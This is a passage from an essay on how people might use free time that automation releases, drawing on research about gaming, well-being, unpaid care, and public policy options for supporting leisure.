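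People who *choose* shorter hours describe their time differently. Kamerāde, Balderson and colleagues report interviews with 40 people in Britain and Ireland who had cut or limited their hours, mainly for reasons other than childcare or ill health. They spent the time volunteering, exercising, resting, and caring for friends and relatives. Some had left tedious or exhausting jobs. Others had been ill or had seen someone close to them die young, and had decided that time mattered more than money. The researchers looked for people who were fairly satisfied with their hours, so the interviews show that working less can go well but not how often it does.

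Young men have spent much of their extra leisure playing computer games. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2017) asked whether better games had drawn young men out of work, or whether men without work played more because they had more time. They found that gaming and other recreational computing is a "leisure luxury" for young men, meaning that when their total leisure rises by 1%, their time on it rises by more than 1%. Young men's gaming since 2004 had grown even faster than this pattern predicts, and the researchers attributed the excess to better games.

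In the earlier model of when people work at all, a better game makes an hour of free time more valuable, and so raises the lowest wage for which a person will give it up. Aguiar and colleagues calculated that better games and computers explained about half of the increase in young men's leisure and would cut their working hours by 1.5% to 3%, or about half an hour to an hour and a quarter of a 40-hour week. In the published version (2020), they define young men as those aged 21 to 30. For this estimate, they assumed that the extra gaming was due to better games and not, say, a new fashion among friends.

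Whether this is a bad use of time depends on one's view of a good life. An economist may count it as a gain, since the men prefer it to the alternatives, but Ober and Tasioulas would not. Besides the objection that winning a game produces nothing of value, they argue that the point of most games is fun, not achievement, as when factory workers kick a ball around at lunch. They add that work, unlike virtual reality, teaches people about a world that resists them. This is a strong objection to a life of nothing but games, but a much weaker one to gardening, repairing a boat or coaching children, which produce something worthwhile in the physical world without pay.

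People can also have too much free time. Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield found in 2021 that Americans' well-being rose with free time up to about two hours a day, then levelled off, and fell beyond about five. Many people with more than five free hours are unemployed, ill or alone, which could explain the fall. So the researchers also asked people to imagine having a given amount of free time every day for months. Those who imagined seven hours expected to feel worse than those who imagined three and a half, unless they pictured spending the time on something productive, such as exercise or a hobby.

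A person who now has three free hours a day would have just over four with a four-day, 32-hour week, and about six and a half with a fifteen-hour week. On these figures, the four-day week would not leave people worse off, and neither would the fifteen-hour week if they had something to do. But how people imagine idleness may reflect the habits of a society that respects being busy.

### Care and other unpaid work

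Much of the time that automation frees will not become leisure, because someone has to look after children and elderly parents. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that women worldwide do about three-quarters of all unpaid care work, averaging 4 hours and 25 minutes a day against 1 hour and 23 minutes for men. If a law gives a couple Fridays off, and she spends hers caring for his mother while he goes fishing, only he gains leisure. Care can be rewarding in moderation. Chan and colleagues report that grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, but those who are a child's main carers are often under strain.

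Automation can also create unpaid work. In *Unpaid Work in the AI Age*, the economist Diane Coyle (2026) points out that people now scan their own groceries and plan their own trips, jobs that cashiers and travel agents used to do for pay. Official statistics record little of this work, so a country can look more productive partly because businesses have handed tasks to their customers. AI may reverse some of this shift. For example, a British lawyer might charge £12,000 to settle a dead parent's estate, but a chatbot can increasingly do much of the paperwork for free.

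### What legislators could provide

Governments could begin by taking up less of people's time. Coyle cites an estimate by the journalist Annie Lowrey that Americans spend six working days a year, or nearly an hour a week, on government bureaucracy such as tax returns and licence renewals. In Google's data on how Americans use its chatbot, the share of conversations about government services and civic duties is nearly twenty times the share of time people spend on those tasks. Coyle complains that governments have mostly used AI to save the state money rather than to save citizens time. Halving the six days would give every adult about half an hour a week without affecting any jobs.

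Publicly funded childcare and home care would increase women's leisure more than a shorter working week alone would. These services would also need staff, so a country that had automated its warehouses could employ the displaced workers in care.

Lottery winners like to take unpaid leave, which suggests another measure, a right to take several months off and return to the same job. In *The Future of Leisure*, the writer Andy Spence (2026) recalls that a sympathetic boss let him take a year off to travel. A law could give the same chance to workers with less sympathetic bosses, though only those with savings or other income could use it.

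People need places to go, but Marienthal's free library showed that places alone are not enough. Spence argues that free time becomes leisure only when it comes with structure, income and status, and that online platforms will otherwise absorb it. This is an opinion, not a finding, but it fits what happened in Marienthal. A choir that rehearses every Wednesday and relies on its singers provides more structure than a concert hall that anyone may visit. Legislators can support such groups with cheap rooms, insurance and paid organisers, and can keep sports centres and colleges open during people's new free hours.

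Education matters because, as Aristotle said, people have to learn how to use leisure. It also measurably benefits adults without work. Kamerāde, Balderson and colleagues report that unemployed British women gained about as much mental health from government training and job schemes as from a job, and that schemes teaching skills helped more than those offering advice or subsidised work. Men also gained from the schemes, but gained more from a job. Chan and colleagues link hobbies and the arts to better mental health and slower mental decline in older people, though people in good health find it easier to keep up a hobby.

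Some people will want to be useful as well as busy, and governments can create roles for them. In the 1930s the American government paid young men in the Civilian Conservation Corps to plant trees and build parks. Anna Aizer and her co-authors found that men who took part for longer lived about a year longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives, although the programme had no visible effect on their jobs or wages at first. The recruits were poor and the country was in a depression, so the food and pay may have mattered as much as the work. A modern version could offer a day or two a week in conservation, sport or care, with enough responsibility that somebody would notice if a volunteer didn't turn up.

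### Should the state steer leisure?

Governments have organised their citizens' leisure for very different ends. In 1936 the French government introduced two weeks of paid holiday and appointed a minister, Léo Lagrange, who arranged cheap rail tickets so that workers could travel to the seaside. In the same years the Nazi organisation *Kraft durch Freude* ("Strength through Joy") ran cruises, concerts and hiking trips to bind German workers to the regime. Both gave people holidays they could not otherwise have afforded. But the French workers could go where they liked and still had free unions and newspapers.

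Liberals such as Rose would give people time and let them decide how to spend it. This still allows a good deal of public provision. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1980s that a liberal state may subsidise the arts to preserve a rich range of choices for later generations, as long as it does not do so on the grounds that opera is better than football. Perfectionists think the state may go further and favour activities that develop people's abilities. In practice the two groups often agree on what to fund. Both would pay for music lessons, for example, but they disagree about what to do if people who have had the lessons prefer to watch television.

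People who want the state to steer how citizens use their leisure can reply that companies already do this. Game designers and social networks study what keeps people on the screen, and if the state stays out, it leaves the steering to them. This is a fair argument for rules about design, such as a ban on features that work like slot machines. It is a much weaker argument for limiting how many hours adults may play, because that would treat them as less competent to manage their free time than to vote.

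The case for steering how people spend their free time is stronger with children, who are still forming their tastes. From the late 1990s Iceland funded sports and music to give teenagers other things to do, and combined this with stricter rules on alcohol and an evening curfew. The share of 15- and 16-year-olds who had been drunk in the past month fell from 42% in 1998 to 5% in 2016, though teenage drinking fell in many other countries too. China relied on prohibition, limiting under-18s in 2021 to three hours of online games in a normal week. David Zendle and his co-authors studied a looser limit from 2019 and found no sign that it had reduced heavy gaming.
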